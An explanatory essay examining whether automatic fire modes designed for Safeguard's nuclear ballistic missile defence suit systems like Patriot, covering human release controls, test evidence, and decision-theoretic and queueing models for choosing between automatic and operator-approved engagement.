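# Automatic engagement modes built for nuclear war, and why they may not suit other uses

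## What an automatic engagement mode is, and the argument about nuclear war

An automatic engagement mode is a setting in which an air or missile defence system fires at an object unless a person stops it. Some attacks leave no time for an operator to approve each shot, and the opening of a nuclear war is the extreme case. A setting that suits the first salvo of a nuclear war may be wrong for other fighting, where allied and civilian aircraft share the sky with the enemy's and no single missed target would destroy a city. The engineering psychologist John Hawley made this argument in *Patriot Wars* (2017) about two American systems. Safeguard, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s, was a defence against nuclear-armed ballistic missiles. Patriot, which the US Army first fielded in January 1984, defends against aircraft and, since later upgrades, shorter-range ballistic missiles.

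The argument is relevant to many more systems than these two. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) examine 28 air defence systems and cite an estimate that 89 states operate weapons of this general type. They write that such systems usually run in one of two modes. In one, an operator authorises each launch, and in the other, the system can detect and fire at targets by itself, within limits that people programmed beforehand.

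### From radar contact to missile flight

An engagement consists of assigning a weapon to a detected object, firing the weapon and guiding it to the object. The engagement mode determines which of those steps the machine takes alone and which need a person. Bode and Watts list the equipment involved: radars that search, track and direct fire; a command module that processes the radar data and plots possible interception points; launchers; and interceptors, usually missiles.

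When the radar picks up an object, the system opens a track, which is a running record of the object's position, motion and assigned type. The computer then uses the object's trajectory and speed to classify it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. Identification is the separate task of working out whose object it is. The system checks the track against engagement zones, which planners draw up from the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft. Some systems also use "identification, friend or foe" equipment, which sends a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. People also help with identification, because they may know things the radar cannot measure, such as that a damaged allied aircraft is returning off its planned route with a dead transponder.

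The next step is to determine whether the object is hostile and whether the unit may lawfully shoot at it. That depends on the rules of engagement, the orders on when a unit may use force. If several tracks are threatening, the command module uses its programmed criteria to rank them in the order the unit should engage them.

The next step is the decision to fire, which is where Hawley says Patriot's two modes differ. In semi-automatic mode, the system recommends a shot but does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts the engagement. After launch, the missile manoeuvres towards its target in both modes, and the operator can still abort it in flight.

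Automatic mode changes the default at one step out of many. If the operator does nothing, the system launches a missile, whereas in semi-automatic mode it does not fire. An operator may do nothing because he is busy with another track, is unsure, or has not noticed. The danger in semi-automatic mode is that a real threat then gets through, while in automatic mode it is that the system fires at something that was not a threat.

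Suppose, for illustration, that the last useful moment to launch comes 30 seconds after the system has settled on a target, and that a careful check of the track takes 40 seconds. In semi-automatic mode, an operator who finishes the check loses the chance to intercept. In automatic mode, the missile launches at least ten seconds before the check is over, and after that the operator can only abort it before it hits. Time also limits the earlier human contributions. An operator can still supply outside information about a track in automatic mode, but it matters only if it reaches the console and the operator acts on it before the system fires, or at the latest before the missile hits.

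### Who approves what

Semi-automatic mode keeps the operator "in the loop," meaning he must approve each shot, while automatic mode puts him "on the loop," meaning he watches the system work and can intervene.

Researchers distinguish in-the-loop from on-the-loop control differently. Bode and Watts use a five-level scale based on work by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey. At the top level, people deliberate about a specific target before they start an attack. At the second, they choose from a list that a program suggests. At the third, the program selects the target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, the program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto it. At the bottom, the program selects and attacks with no human involvement. On this scale, approving a target that a program has selected counts as being on the loop, whereas Hawley describes Patriot's semi-automatic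 mode as very much an in-the-loop arrangement. Bode and Watts argue that when a system works at machine speed, required approval can become a time-limited veto in practice. An operator with a few seconds and no independent way to check a recommendation will tend to accept it unless something looks obviously wrong. The rules would still require consent before any missile is launched, though that consent would carry little information.

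Approval of a single shot is also different from release authority, which is the power to permit weapons to be used at all. A senior commander can hold release authority and never see an individual track. In Safeguard, roughly as Hawley describes it, somebody gave permission to begin and the system mostly took over after that. A system can also have broad permission from above and still require an operator to authorise every launch. The statement that a human authorised the use of a weapon can therefore be true of both modes, whether that person permitted firing in general or looked at the particular object that the missile hit.

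US policy distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by who selects the target. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive on autonomy in weapon systems, a semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find, track, identify and prioritise potential targets by itself, and even time the shot. An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention, even if an operator can override it. A system in automatic mode is therefore autonomous even when a crew is watching it. The same equipment can fall into either category depending on its mode. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), an edition of the directive annotated by Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 version, gives Patriot and the Navy's Aegis combat system as examples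 of weapons whose modes differ in autonomy.

The same directive supplies the standard term "unintended engagement," which means using force against people or things that the commanders or operators did not mean American forces to target. The definition also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A fratricide is an unintended engagement that hits one's own or allied forces. Mistakenly shooting down an airliner would be an unintended engagement but not a fratricide.

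The earlier definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted, covered force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that human operators did not mean to attack. Read literally, the 2023 definition also covers a missile that narrowly misses a friendly aircraft, which the earlier one did not. The definition may change again, since the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive updated within 90 days.

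The test in the directive's 2023 text is what people intended, but in automatic mode nobody need have formed any intention about the particular track. Their intentions have to be inferred from the orders they gave and the limits they set when they switched the mode on. A shot can therefore follow the program perfectly and still be unintended. The directive allows for this by listing faulty human-machine interaction and unanticipated battlefield situations as causes of failure, alongside software errors and malfunctions. It also says that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, and it expressly rejects the alternative of never firing. The policy therefore accepts some chance of a wrong shot. How large a chance is acceptable must depend on what the defenders stand to lose by holding fire, which is why nuclear war matters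 to the argument.

### Hawley's claim

Hawley was an air defence officer in the early 1970s and worked on development studies for Patriot from the end of that decade. Later, at the US Army Research Laboratory, he led the Army's internal effort to improve the vigilance of Patriot operators after the system shot down two allied aircraft in 2003.

Safeguard was nearly autonomous, and Hawley considers that reasonable for its task, which was to fight the first salvo of an all-out nuclear war at the edge of space. Its designers meant it for a context in which, he writes, "all bets are off" and "risk tolerance is very high", meaning that a commander accepts a greater chance of a wrong shot in return for stopping more real threats. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and ambiguous and the potential for mistakes in classification and identification is considerably greater. Hawley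 says Safeguard's level of automation was not appropriate for that mission. Yet an engineer at the prime contractor told him that Patriot's automatic mode had adopted Safeguard's engagement logic. He thinks the mistake was to carry the mode across without thinking critically about how the two systems differed.

Hawley accepts that automatic firing may be necessary in a saturation attack, in which more threats arrive together than the defenders can handle one by one. He also warns that operators who trust the machine too little can interfere so much that it cannot function. His early studies supported the limited finding that automatic mode was unsuitable for Patriot against conventional air threats. The engagement algorithms were too "brittle" for that setting, meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

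Hawley can draw on decades of studies, tests and an accident investigation for Patriot, but his judgement about Safeguard takes up only a few sentences of an essay that he calls a mostly personal story. He does not give Safeguard's error rates, estimate the consequences of a wrong shot, or explain how its crews would have known that a war had started. The judgement may well be right, but a reader who wants to apply it elsewhere has to know which features of nuclear war it depends on.

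### Four conditions inside the claim

The idea that all bets are off covers at least four different things. They tend to appear together when people imagine a nuclear first salvo, and each supports automatic firing for a different reason.

The most familiar condition is that a person has too little time. Hawley says that the details of engaging a ballistic missile are too complex and too brief for direct human participation, and in a large salvo an operator must divide the same few minutes or seconds among many tracks. Conventional attacks can leave just as little time. That was true of the conventionally armed Scud missiles that Iraq fired in 1991, and the American directive gives supervised systems that defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks" an easier path to approval without mentioning nuclear weapons. The lack of time shows that a person cannot do the job, but it gives no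 reason to think the machine will do it accurately.

Accuracy depends much more on whether innocent objects are in view. At the edge of space there are no airliners or fighters returning to base, so a system that fires at anything following the path of an incoming warhead has few chances to hit something it should have spared. In the lower atmosphere, the same system would have many more. Whether innocent objects are in view depends on where the interception happens, however terrible the war. A nuclear-armed bomber or cruise missile can be flying among other aircraft, while a conventional missile can be high above the atmosphere, away from them.

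Hawley's phrase about risk tolerance raises a separate issue, which is how the possible losses compare. If a missed warhead may kill a city's population, a commander can accept many wasted or mistaken shots to stop it, but would accept far fewer to stop one aircraft with conventional bombs. This is a judgement about values, and better radar would not settle it. A high tolerance for error is justified only if a wrong shot is a much smaller loss than a missed warhead, so the consequences of a wrong shot have to be examined too, including any effect it might have on an adversary who is watching.

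The last condition is that war has already begun and the defenders know it. An object on a ballistic path is much more likely to be an attack during a nuclear exchange than on an ordinary day, when it might be a test launch or an equipment fault. The engagement logic can determine that an object is falling towards a defended area, but people have to conclude from wider evidence that two states are at war. In Safeguard's case, the green light had to convey that conclusion. This condition is especially hard to meet for the "first salvo", because that salvo may be how the defenders learn that they are at war.

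These conditions do not always occur together. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a war was clearly under way and Patriot crews had very little time to deal with ballistic missiles, but the sky was full of allied aircraft and the incoming missiles did not threaten nuclear destruction. In a false warning during peacetime, time would be short, the space above the atmosphere nearly empty and the apparent stakes as high as they can be, so three of the four conditions would seem to hold. But there would be no actual war, and the whole decision to let the system fire would depend on there being one.

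## Safeguard: what the computer decided and what people kept

Safeguard split the work between people and a computer at the point where a nuclear war would begin. People decided whether the country was under attack and whether the defenders could use nuclear weapons. After that, the computer picked the targets, chose and launched the interceptors, steered them and detonated their warheads.

Bell Laboratories designed Safeguard for the US Army, and the engineers who built it left two detailed accounts. *SAFEGUARD SYSTEM*, a chapter of Bell Laboratories' project history, describes the whole system. *SAFEGUARD Data-Processing System*, a 1975 supplement to the Bell System Technical Journal, covers the software. Because the builders wrote both and kept some performance figures in a classified volume, these accounts are better evidence of how the designers meant Safeguard to work than of how well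 it would have worked.

### The site in North Dakota

Safeguard's main purpose was to protect the underground silos of Minuteman, the land-based intercontinental missile the United States could use to strike back after an attack. Its predecessor, Sentinel, was meant to protect cities, but the government changed the objective and the name in 1969. The Safeguard plan allowed for up to twelve sites, but a 1972 arms treaty and Congress's refusal to authorise a site at Washington left only one, near Grand Forks in North Dakota, with a command centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. A warhead that got past this site would probably have fallen on a missile field rather than a city, which affects how much risk of wrong shots the defence could justify.

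The site's two radars steered their beams electronically, so a beam could jump from one point in the sky to another without the radar turning. The Perimeter Acquisition Radar had a single face with 6,888 antenna elements. It searched for missiles at long range and tracked them, but it did not guide interceptors. The Missile Site Radar had four faces of 5,001 elements each and covered the whole sky. It could detect small objects several hundred nautical miles away, track the interceptors and transmit their steering orders.

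Both types of interceptor had nuclear warheads. Spartan was a three-stage missile for long-range interceptions above the atmosphere. Sprint was a smaller, two-stage missile that accelerated very quickly to intercept anything that got past Spartan into the atmosphere.

In the supplement's overview paper, Brown, Fabisch and Rifenberg (1975) explain that the system needed such a fast computer because its programs had to send new commands to the radar at least every few milliseconds and finish their calculations between one radar event and the next. They put the peak load at about 10 million instructions a second, which the missile site shared among as many as ten processors. No crew could have pointed a radar beam at that rate, so the designers had to automate the radar, however far they trusted the machine. They had more choice about who should decide which objects to shoot at.

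### One engagement, from detection to burst

D. W. Meseke's paper in *SAFEGUARD Data-Processing System* lists the missile site's functions roughly in the order it had to perform them: surveillance, tracking, target selection, planning for each type of interceptor, and guidance. In most attacks, the long-range radar would have started the sequence by detecting an object and opening a track.

A radar detects many things besides missiles. In *SENTINEL SYSTEM*, Bell Laboratories listed the false targets that the long-range radar had to deal with: aircraft, satellites, meteors and the aurora, whose charged particles reflect radio waves. The ground and chaff (strips of metal that an attacker releases to confuse radar) also produced unwanted signals, and nuclear explosions would have caused further interference.

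The software used several checks to remove these objects. *SAFEGUARD SYSTEM EVALUATION*, the project history's chapter on testing, mentions a test for meteors, a comparison with known objects, and a test of whether the object would come down in the continental United States. A few seconds of tracking were enough to calculate an impact point. The impact test must have removed many objects, since a satellite stays in orbit and an aircraft does not follow a ballistic path. An object falling towards a missile field in North Dakota has few innocent explanations. But it could have been launched by accident or without authorisation, and its trajectory would look the same as that of a deliberate attack.

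An attacking missile's empty fuel tanks also travel near the reentry vehicle, the shell that carries the warhead down through the atmosphere, and break up on the way. The software therefore worked out which defended assets the attack threatened and what type of launch had produced the group of objects, then ranked the objects by the estimated probability that each was a reentry vehicle. Light debris loses speed earlier than a dense warhead, so the missile-site radar could also help tell them apart closer in by measuring how much the air slowed each object.

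That probability helped the system distinguish a warhead from a piece of tank from the same missile, which is a narrower question than whether a track was hostile. Most of the software's work was classification, and the trajectory provided most of the information needed for identification. That division suited the nearly empty space above the atmosphere.

Next, the software chose an interceptor and where and when it should meet the target. Its allocation of Spartans depended on the system's defence mode. Every interception would have been a nuclear explosion, which could black out part of the radar's view and destroy other interceptors through radiation and shock. The planning programs therefore looked for interception points that limited these effects. For Sprint, they also avoided angles of approach at which the missile could correct its aim only by speeding up or slowing down.

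The Spartan plans had to avoid the corridors through which outgoing Minuteman missiles would climb, because the space above the site would have contained friendly objects as well as enemy ones. The designers could handle the friendly missiles with a geometric rule because the silos were fixed and the planners knew roughly where the missiles would fly.

The system did not pause before launch for anyone to approve the shot. The computer sent the orders, and the launch equipment could quickly test the missile first. Spartan left its cell at 5 degrees from the vertical. The launch equipment threw Sprint out of its cell, and the first stage ignited automatically. The computer used a model of Sprint's planned flight to point the radar, so the radar could start tracking the missile as soon as it had a clear view. The computer then sent steering corrections and commanded the second stage to ignite.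 Finally, it calculated when the interceptor's warhead should explode and sent the burst command.

### The seconds available

Bell Laboratories' *SENTINEL SYSTEM* gives Sprint's flight time to a nearby target only as "within seconds after launch", so the budget below uses round numbers that are physically plausible but not official. It assumes a warhead travels at 7 kilometres a second throughout. In the Spartan case, the long-range radar detects the warhead 3,000 kilometres away, and Spartan meets it at 600 kilometres after flying at an average of 3 kilometres a second. In the Sprint case, the air begins to separate the warhead from lighter debris 150 kilometres before the interception point, and Sprint needs 10 seconds to reach the interception point.

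| | Spartan | Sprint |
|---|---|---|
| Distance the warhead covers before interception | 2,400 km | 150 km |
| Time it takes | about 343 s | about 21 s |
| Flight time of the interceptor | 200 s | 10 s |
| Time left before launch | about 143 s | about 11 s |

A person would have time to look at one Spartan target in the 143 seconds available. With twenty targets, one operator would have about seven seconds for each, and the computer would need part of that time for tracking and planning. In Sprint's 11 seconds, the system would have to measure how the target slowed, choose an interception point and order the launch. If each Sprint launch had required approval, some of the shots would have been lost.

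Sprint left so little time for a decision mainly because the best evidence came late. At the assumed speed, the missile-site radar could have seen a warhead more than a minute before it arrived. But the radar could not make the measurement that most clearly distinguished the warhead from the debris until the air had begun to slow the objects. Deciding earlier would have given people more time but left the system with less evidence.

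More time could be available for the decision to release the weapons. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and the Colorado centre received warnings from sensors outside Safeguard, including data on submarine-launched missiles, which can arrive much sooner. Release still had to take less time than in any system the Nuclear Weapon System Safety Committee had reviewed before, according to *DATA PROCESSING SYSTEM*, the project history's chapter on the computers. Earlier Army safety arrangements had relied on keeping the responsible officers close to the weapon, but Safeguard's officers had to release missiles several hundred miles away.

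### What people kept

The president first had to authorise the use of nuclear weapons, according to *BALLISTIC MISSILE DEFENSE CENTER*, another chapter of the project history. Staff at the Continental Air Defense Command's operations centre, also inside Cheyenne Mountain, then entered a coded message called the Nuclear Employment Authority. Equipment in North Dakota decoded the message and passed it to the crew's displays and to the software. Staff could use the same equipment to withdraw the authority.

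Every missile cell also had a physical lock, an electromechanical switch that the Safeguard command centre could enable with a second coded message. Until the switch moved to its enabled position, it interrupted one of the launch-order signals and the circuits that charged and triggered the missile's firing unit, so a mistaken launch order from the software would have reached an open circuit. During exercises, when the computer responded to simulated attacks, further equipment cut the command paths to the launchers.

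The commander in Colorado also had a console with several named controls. Bell Laboratories listed the controls without defining them, so the last column of this table is an interpretation of their names.

| Control | Applied to | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile Identification Enable | The whole system | Lets the software treat tracks as hostile |
| Spartan Hold Fire | The whole system | Stops further Spartan launches |
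| Nuclear Enable Inhibit | The whole system | Blocks the enabling of nuclear weapons |
| Hold Fire | One target | Prevents a launch at that target |
| Cease Engage | One target | Ends an engagement that has started |
| Force Intercept | One target | Orders a shot that the software has not chosen |

If this reading is right, Hostile Identification Enable let people decide when the software could begin to classify anything as hostile. People would then have kept the judgement that a war had begun, which could not be made from trajectory data alone. Monitoring equipment at the software laboratory could record the use of this control and of the Nuclear Employment Authority in the computer's status unit, which suggests that the two were separate signals and that Hostile Identification Enable was more than a console label.

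Officers could also influence engagements before they began. The Tactical Director, who worked under the commander, could control the defence mode and the allocation of missiles. The test plans list three basic operating modes: Accidental Launch, Pindown Response and Minuteman Defense. A pindown attack keeps missiles in their silos by exploding warheads above them. By choosing a mode, an officer would have decided how the computer should use its interceptors before seeing any of the tracks the decision would apply to.

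The first of these modes complicates Hawley's appeal to all-out nuclear war, because an accidental launch would happen without such a war, though one could still break out if the two governments misunderstood each other. The defenders would have just as little time to hit the warhead, but much stronger reasons to be careful about each explosion.

The engineers called an order from above a "directive" if an officer at the radar or missile site had to act on it, and a "control" if it took effect there automatically. A directive took a few seconds longer, but it gave somebody at the site a chance to notice a mistake.

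### Was Safeguard nearly autonomous?

Hawley describes Safeguard as nearly autonomous, and its builders' description supports him. *SAFEGUARD SYSTEM* says that the engineers automated tactical functions wherever this was feasible and cost-effective, and it describes man as "a controller rather than an operator". People could intervene in many ways, but the sequence had to wait for only one human action, system release.

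The release was still a strong control, since no interceptor could leave its cell without it. Under the current US directive's definition, Safeguard became autonomous at release, and a commander's Cease Engage button would not have changed that.

On paper, these buttons gave people real power over individual shots, but the builders' other decisions suggest that the defence did not depend on anyone using them. The command centre's computer had one processor and no spare, while the missile site's had ten. The engineers accepted this because the command centre did not control radars or missiles in flight, and they judged that a less reliable computer there would not materially weaken the defence. The command centre's data channels ran at 4,800 bits a second, whereas the missile-site computer could exchange 200 million bits a second with its radar and other equipment. An officer needs only a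 summary of the battle, but a summary may not contain enough information to justify overruling the computer about one object.

The crew would have seen least during the heaviest attack, because when the missile-site computer ran short of capacity, it gave the radar and Sprint priority over displays, communications and Spartan. This makes sense if the aim is to stop as many warheads as possible. But it also means that the crew could have lost their view of the battle while the software was running in a condition that the engineers had not had time to test fully.

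Even with a complete picture, an officer would have found errors hard to recognise. When the engineers ran simulated attacks, they could predict the overall result, but how the system reached it varied from run to run. Unexpected results often looked like faults at first, but analysis showed that most were normal responses to unlikely events. The engineers had recordings and time to study them, whereas an officer who wanted to stop a Sprint would have had a few seconds to decide whether the system had made a mistake or was doing something unusual but correct.

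So Hawley's phrase fairly describes how Safeguard would have fought, but it leaves out how hard the designers made it for the fighting to start. Most of that protection lay in the coded messages, the switches in the cells and the president's authority, not in the logic that selected and engaged targets. Engineers who reused that logic in another system would not have gained the protection.

### Tests and a short service life

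Safeguard was never used in combat, so the evidence about its accuracy comes from tests and simulations. Starting in 1970, the engineers ran 70 test operations at Meck Island, in the Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. They used a prototype of the missile-site radar and, in many of the tests, real ballistic missiles as targets. Twelve operations failed. Problems with the targets caused four failures, Sprint and Spartan missiles caused three each, and computer hardware caused one. In the remaining case, the system misclassified an object in an error involving a rocket tank. The engineers attributed the error to a peculiarity of that mission, which they repeated successfully.

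One classification error in 70 operations does not show how often the system would fire at the wrong thing. In some of the operations, it only tracked targets and fired no interceptor. The engineers also knew what they had launched and deliberately kept debris low. They were testing whether the system could track and hit a warhead. To estimate the rate of wrong shots, they would have needed to test it against many ambiguous or harmless objects, in roughly the proportions that the radars would detect in service.

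The tests also left out much of what would have made a real attack difficult. Meck had no long-range radar, only a few interceptors, and no nuclear explosions to disturb the signals. The engineers could not test the planning of a whole battle there, so they relied on simulation. They validated the simulations against the live flights, which provided good evidence about how the missiles flew and how well the radar tracked, but weaker evidence about a large attack, because no live test resembled one.

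The test programme shows even less about the operators. To make the simulations repeatable, the engineers wrote software that carried out planned sequences of console operations, and they later used it in live missions to reduce the number of actions operators had to perform. Removing differences in human response from the results was a sound way to look for software faults, but it meant the tests could not show whether an operator would have noticed a bad engagement and stopped it in time.

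A software team can also correctly build the part that starts an action but forget the part that stops it. In *SAFEGUARD Data-Processing System*, Meseke describes a case in which one function was supposed to stop an action that another had started. The written requirements only implied this, and the programmers missed it until they tested the functions together. Meseke does not identify the action, so it may have had nothing to do with firing.

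The final tests of the whole system were more limited than planned. Bell Laboratories had intended to run about 12 basic tests and 25 more that would overload the system. After the arms agreements reduced Safeguard to a single site, Bell Laboratories settled on eight basic tests. The tests at full attack strength used only the nominal level of traffic. The Army accepted the command centre in October 1974, and the contractors finished installing and testing the system early in 1975. Congress voted to close the site later that year, and the Army shut it down in early 1976.

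Nobody can therefore say how often Safeguard would have fired at the wrong object in a war. A longer service life would not have answered the question either, because the radars could have produced any number of false tracks in peacetime without causing a launch, as long as the president withheld release and the switches in the missile cells stayed open.

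## How speed trades against the risk of a wrong shot

Even if someone had measured Safeguard's rate of wrong shots, that rate alone would not be enough to judge whether its automation was justified. A commander also has to know how high a rate is acceptable, which depends on how much harm a wrong shot and a missed threat would each do, how rare real threats are and how quickly the chance to intercept runs out.

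### The firing threshold

Suppose a battery is tracking one object and must either fire now or never fire at it. Let p be the probability that the object is hostile, L the loss if a real threat gets through, and W the loss from hitting something innocent. A shot prevents a fraction e of L on average, so e is roughly the chance that the interceptor works.

If the battery holds fire, its expected loss (the average over many decisions like this one) is p·L. If it fires, it expects to lose p·(1 − e)·L to threats that the interceptor fails to stop, plus (1 − p)·W to wrong shots. Firing is therefore better when

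p·e·L > (1 − p)·W

or, solving for p, when

p > W / (W + e·L).

The right-hand side is the firing threshold. The three cases below are illustrations with invented numbers, and they count every loss in lives.

| Illustration | L | e | W | Firing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warhead bound for a city | 100,000 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.00004 |
| Conventional missile, with a two-seat friendly jet at risk | 20 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
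| Conventional missile, with an airliner at risk | 20 | 0.8 | 200 | 0.93 |

In the city case, the battery should fire at an object that has one chance in 25,000 of being a warhead. The jet and airliner cases involve the same enemy missile and the same interceptor, but the threshold rises from 11% to 93% because a wrong shot would kill 200 people instead of two. The formula applies the full W to every wrong shot, as if the interceptor always hit. If it would hit an innocent aircraft only half the time, the commander should halve W.

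This is a simple case of signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding whether an ambiguous signal comes from the thing one is looking for. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives the theory's usual expected-value equation, which combines the base rate with the payoffs of a correct detection, a miss, a false alarm and a correct rejection. In air defence, the loss is L for a miss, still (1 − e)·L for a correct detection, W for a false alarm and zero for a correct rejection. With those values, the equation gives the same threshold.

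The theory also shows why a commander cannot avoid the trade-off by changing the threshold. For a given quality of evidence, lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Better evidence can reduce both. How to balance the two errors remains a judgement about values, as CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, said of the same problem in screening airline passengers.

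### When real threats are rare

A radar cannot measure p directly. It supplies evidence, and how much that evidence should change the commander's judgment depends on the base rate, the share of all tracks that are hostile. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a track is hostile after the evidence equal the odds implied by the base rate multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely a hostile track is to produce that evidence as an innocent one.

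How often a classifier's "hostile" labels are right depends on the share of tracks that are hostile, as well as on the classifier's accuracy. If a classifier catches 99.9% of threats and mislabels 0.1% of innocent tracks, its "hostile" labels are right about 99.9% of the time when half of all tracks are hostile. If one track in a million is hostile, the same classifier will almost certainly catch the one threat among a million tracks, but it will also mislabel about 1,000 innocent ones, so its "hostile" labels are right about 0.1% of the time.

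Real air defences can face base rates towards the low end. For the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, gave a ratio of 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile. If tracks had come in that proportion, about a fifth of those this imaginary classifier labelled hostile would have been hostile. That is enough to justify firing if the risk is of shooting down a friendly jet, but far too little if the risk is of shooting down an airliner.

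The lowest base rate at which the battery should act on a "hostile" label is about one hostile track in 80 with an airliner at risk, one in 8,000 with a friendly jet at risk, and one in 25 million with a city under threat. So the battery defending the city should fire even when only one track in a million is a warhead, although it would fire about 1,000 wrong shots for every right one. This result depends on W being very small, and holding fire would be better if each wrong shot did as much harm as the loss of more than about 50 lives.

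Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, applied the same reasoning to aircraft identification for the Pentagon's missile defence planners. He imagined four sources of information: a coded radio query, a visual sighting, a device that recognises aircraft types and a shared data network. Each has two or three possible results, which makes 54 combinations. A complete rule specifies whether to declare the aircraft hostile for each combination, and there are about 10 million billion such rules. Ralston cut these to 55 by ranking the combinations by likelihood ratio and considering only rules that treat every combination above some cut-off as hostile.

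Engineers can improve the ranking without knowing where the war will be, because it depends only on how well the sensors perform. The cut-off depends only on the base rate and how harmful each kind of error would be, so engineers cannot expect one chosen at the factory to suit every war.

Ralston's numbers were also invented, but they show how quickly the right rule can change. When 90% of aircraft are friendly and shooting a friend is the worst error, the system should declare an aircraft hostile only if the evidence is at least 81 times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend. That rule catches only 13% of enemy aircraft and mislabels 0.06% of friends. When 99% are friendly, the threshold rises to 891. The strongest evidence the four sources can supply is no reply to the radio query and a "hostile" indication from each of the others, and that combination is only 270 times as likely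 to come from an enemy. It would make the aircraft about 73% likely to be an enemy, short of the 90% required for firing when the errors are weighted this way, so the best rule is never to fire.

Ralston says the share of friendly aircraft in the sky could rise after several days of a successful air campaign, as the enemy loses aircraft. A rule that was sensible on the first day can then become dangerous without any fault in the system. He also worked out a more threatening case, in which half the aircraft are hostile and mistaking an enemy for a friend counts as equally bad as mistaking a friend for an enemy. Many more combinations of evidence then justify declaring an aircraft hostile.

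### What waiting costs

The threshold formula treats the decision as a choice between firing now and never firing, but a battery can often wait. Waiting lets it collect more evidence, but the target gets closer and the chance of stopping it falls.

Suppose that after a short wait the battery would know for certain whether the track was hostile, but that e would have fallen from e₀ to e₁. Waiting is better when

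(1 − p)·W > p·(e₀ − e₁)·L.

The left side is the expected loss that waiting avoids by preventing wrong shots, and the right side is the expected loss that it adds through missed interceptions. Suppose a track has a 30% chance of being hostile and waiting reduces e from 0.8 to 0.5. If the track may be a friendly jet, waiting avoids an expected loss of 1.4 lives but adds an expected loss of 1.8, so firing now is slightly better. If it may be an airliner, waiting avoids an expected loss of 140 lives and still adds 1.8. In the city case, even a wait that lowered e by one percentage point would add an expected loss of 300 lives to avoid a loss of 1.4.

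High stakes therefore make seconds more valuable, which is a better reason for speed than how fast missiles are. Waiting seldom settles the question completely. The less it reveals, the smaller the left side becomes, while the right side stays the same.

### One operator and ten tracks

Waiting is riskier when one operator has to check several tracks at once. If a track stays within reach for 40 seconds and he needs 10 seconds to check it, he can check a single track with 30 seconds to spare. If ten tracks appear together, he can check only four before time runs out for the other six, however good his judgement is.

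Real tracks arrive irregularly, and some take longer to check than others. Operations researchers treat this as a queue of customers who leave if nobody serves them in time. *Queuing with Impatient Customers and Indifferent Clerks* (Barrer, 1957) analysed an early version at the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group. *Queueing Theory with Reneging* (Bocquet, 2005) collected later results for Australia's defence research organisation, including one that fits radar work because a track can disappear while an operator is still identifying it.

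In that result, r is the average number of tracks that arrive during one average check, and T is the time available for each track divided by the length of an average check. One operator then finishes checking a share s of the tracks, where

s = (1 − x) / (1 − r·x), and x = exp((r − 1)·T).

The formula holds for any r except 1. It applies when tracks arrive at random, an operator checks them in order, and most checks are short but a few are long.

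If a check takes 10 seconds on average and 40 seconds are available, T is 4. If one track arrives every 40 seconds on average, r is 0.25 and the operator finishes 96% of the checks. If ten arrive in that time, r is 2.5 and he finishes 40%. In heavy traffic, the share approaches the number of operators divided by r, so a second operator would at best roughly double it. Telling the operator to work faster could raise the share, but quicker checks would usually be less accurate.

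Taking the most dangerous tracks first would help if the operator knew which they were. But Gaver and Jacobs (1999), in *Servicing Impatient Tasks That Have Uncertain Outcomes*, point out that keeping priorities up to date also takes time. In their model, the server may misclassify a task, fail at it, or wrongly believe it is unfinished and start again, any of which can waste time that another task needed. If one check in five ended without an answer and the operator had to repeat it, the average time per track in the example would rise to 12.5 seconds, and he would deal with only 32% of the tracks.

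### The break-even point between the modes

To choose between the modes, a commander has to compare the expected losses from each. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed a general test for such comparisons in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*. It uses the rates of misses and false alarms for the human and the machine, the harms and benefits of each outcome, and the prior probability of the event.

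For the two engagement modes, let p now be the share of the system's recommended targets that really are hostile. In automatic mode, the system fires at all of them. In semi-automatic mode, the operator checks a share s in time, and the rest go unengaged. Of the targets he checks, he approves a share h of the hostile ones and a share f of the innocent ones. Automatic mode is better when

p·e·L·(1 − s·h) > (1 − p)·W·(1 − s·f).

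The left side is the loss that automatic mode prevents by stopping more threats, and the right side is the loss from its extra wrong shots. Suppose the operator approves 95% of the real threats and 10% of the innocent tracks he checks. The table uses his results from the queueing example to show how many of the system's recommended targets must be hostile before automatic mode is the better choice.

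| Illustration | One track every 40 seconds | Ten tracks every 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| City | 0.04% | 0.006% |
| Friendly jet | 56% | 16% |
| Airliner | 99.2% | 95% |

With a friendly jet at risk, heavy traffic changes which mode is better over a wide range of system accuracy. If 20% of the recommended targets are hostile, the commander should use semi-automatic mode when tracks arrive one at a time and automatic mode when they arrive ten at a time. With an airliner at risk, heavy traffic has little effect on the choice. Although the operator then misses most of the threats, automatic fire does less harm only if the system is right at least 95% of the time. In the city case, the battery should use automatic mode even when the operator has plenty of time, because the 9% of warheads he would fail to approve shots against in time would do more harm than the wrong shots he would prevent.

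When the operator is completely overwhelmed, s falls to zero and the break-even point falls to the firing threshold. The break-even point also falls to that threshold if he approves every recommendation he reaches, because h and f are then both 1 and his checks only add delay. The calculation somewhat favors semi-automatic mode, because it assumes a late approved shot is as effective as a prompt one and ignores the operator's power to abort a missile after an automatic launch.

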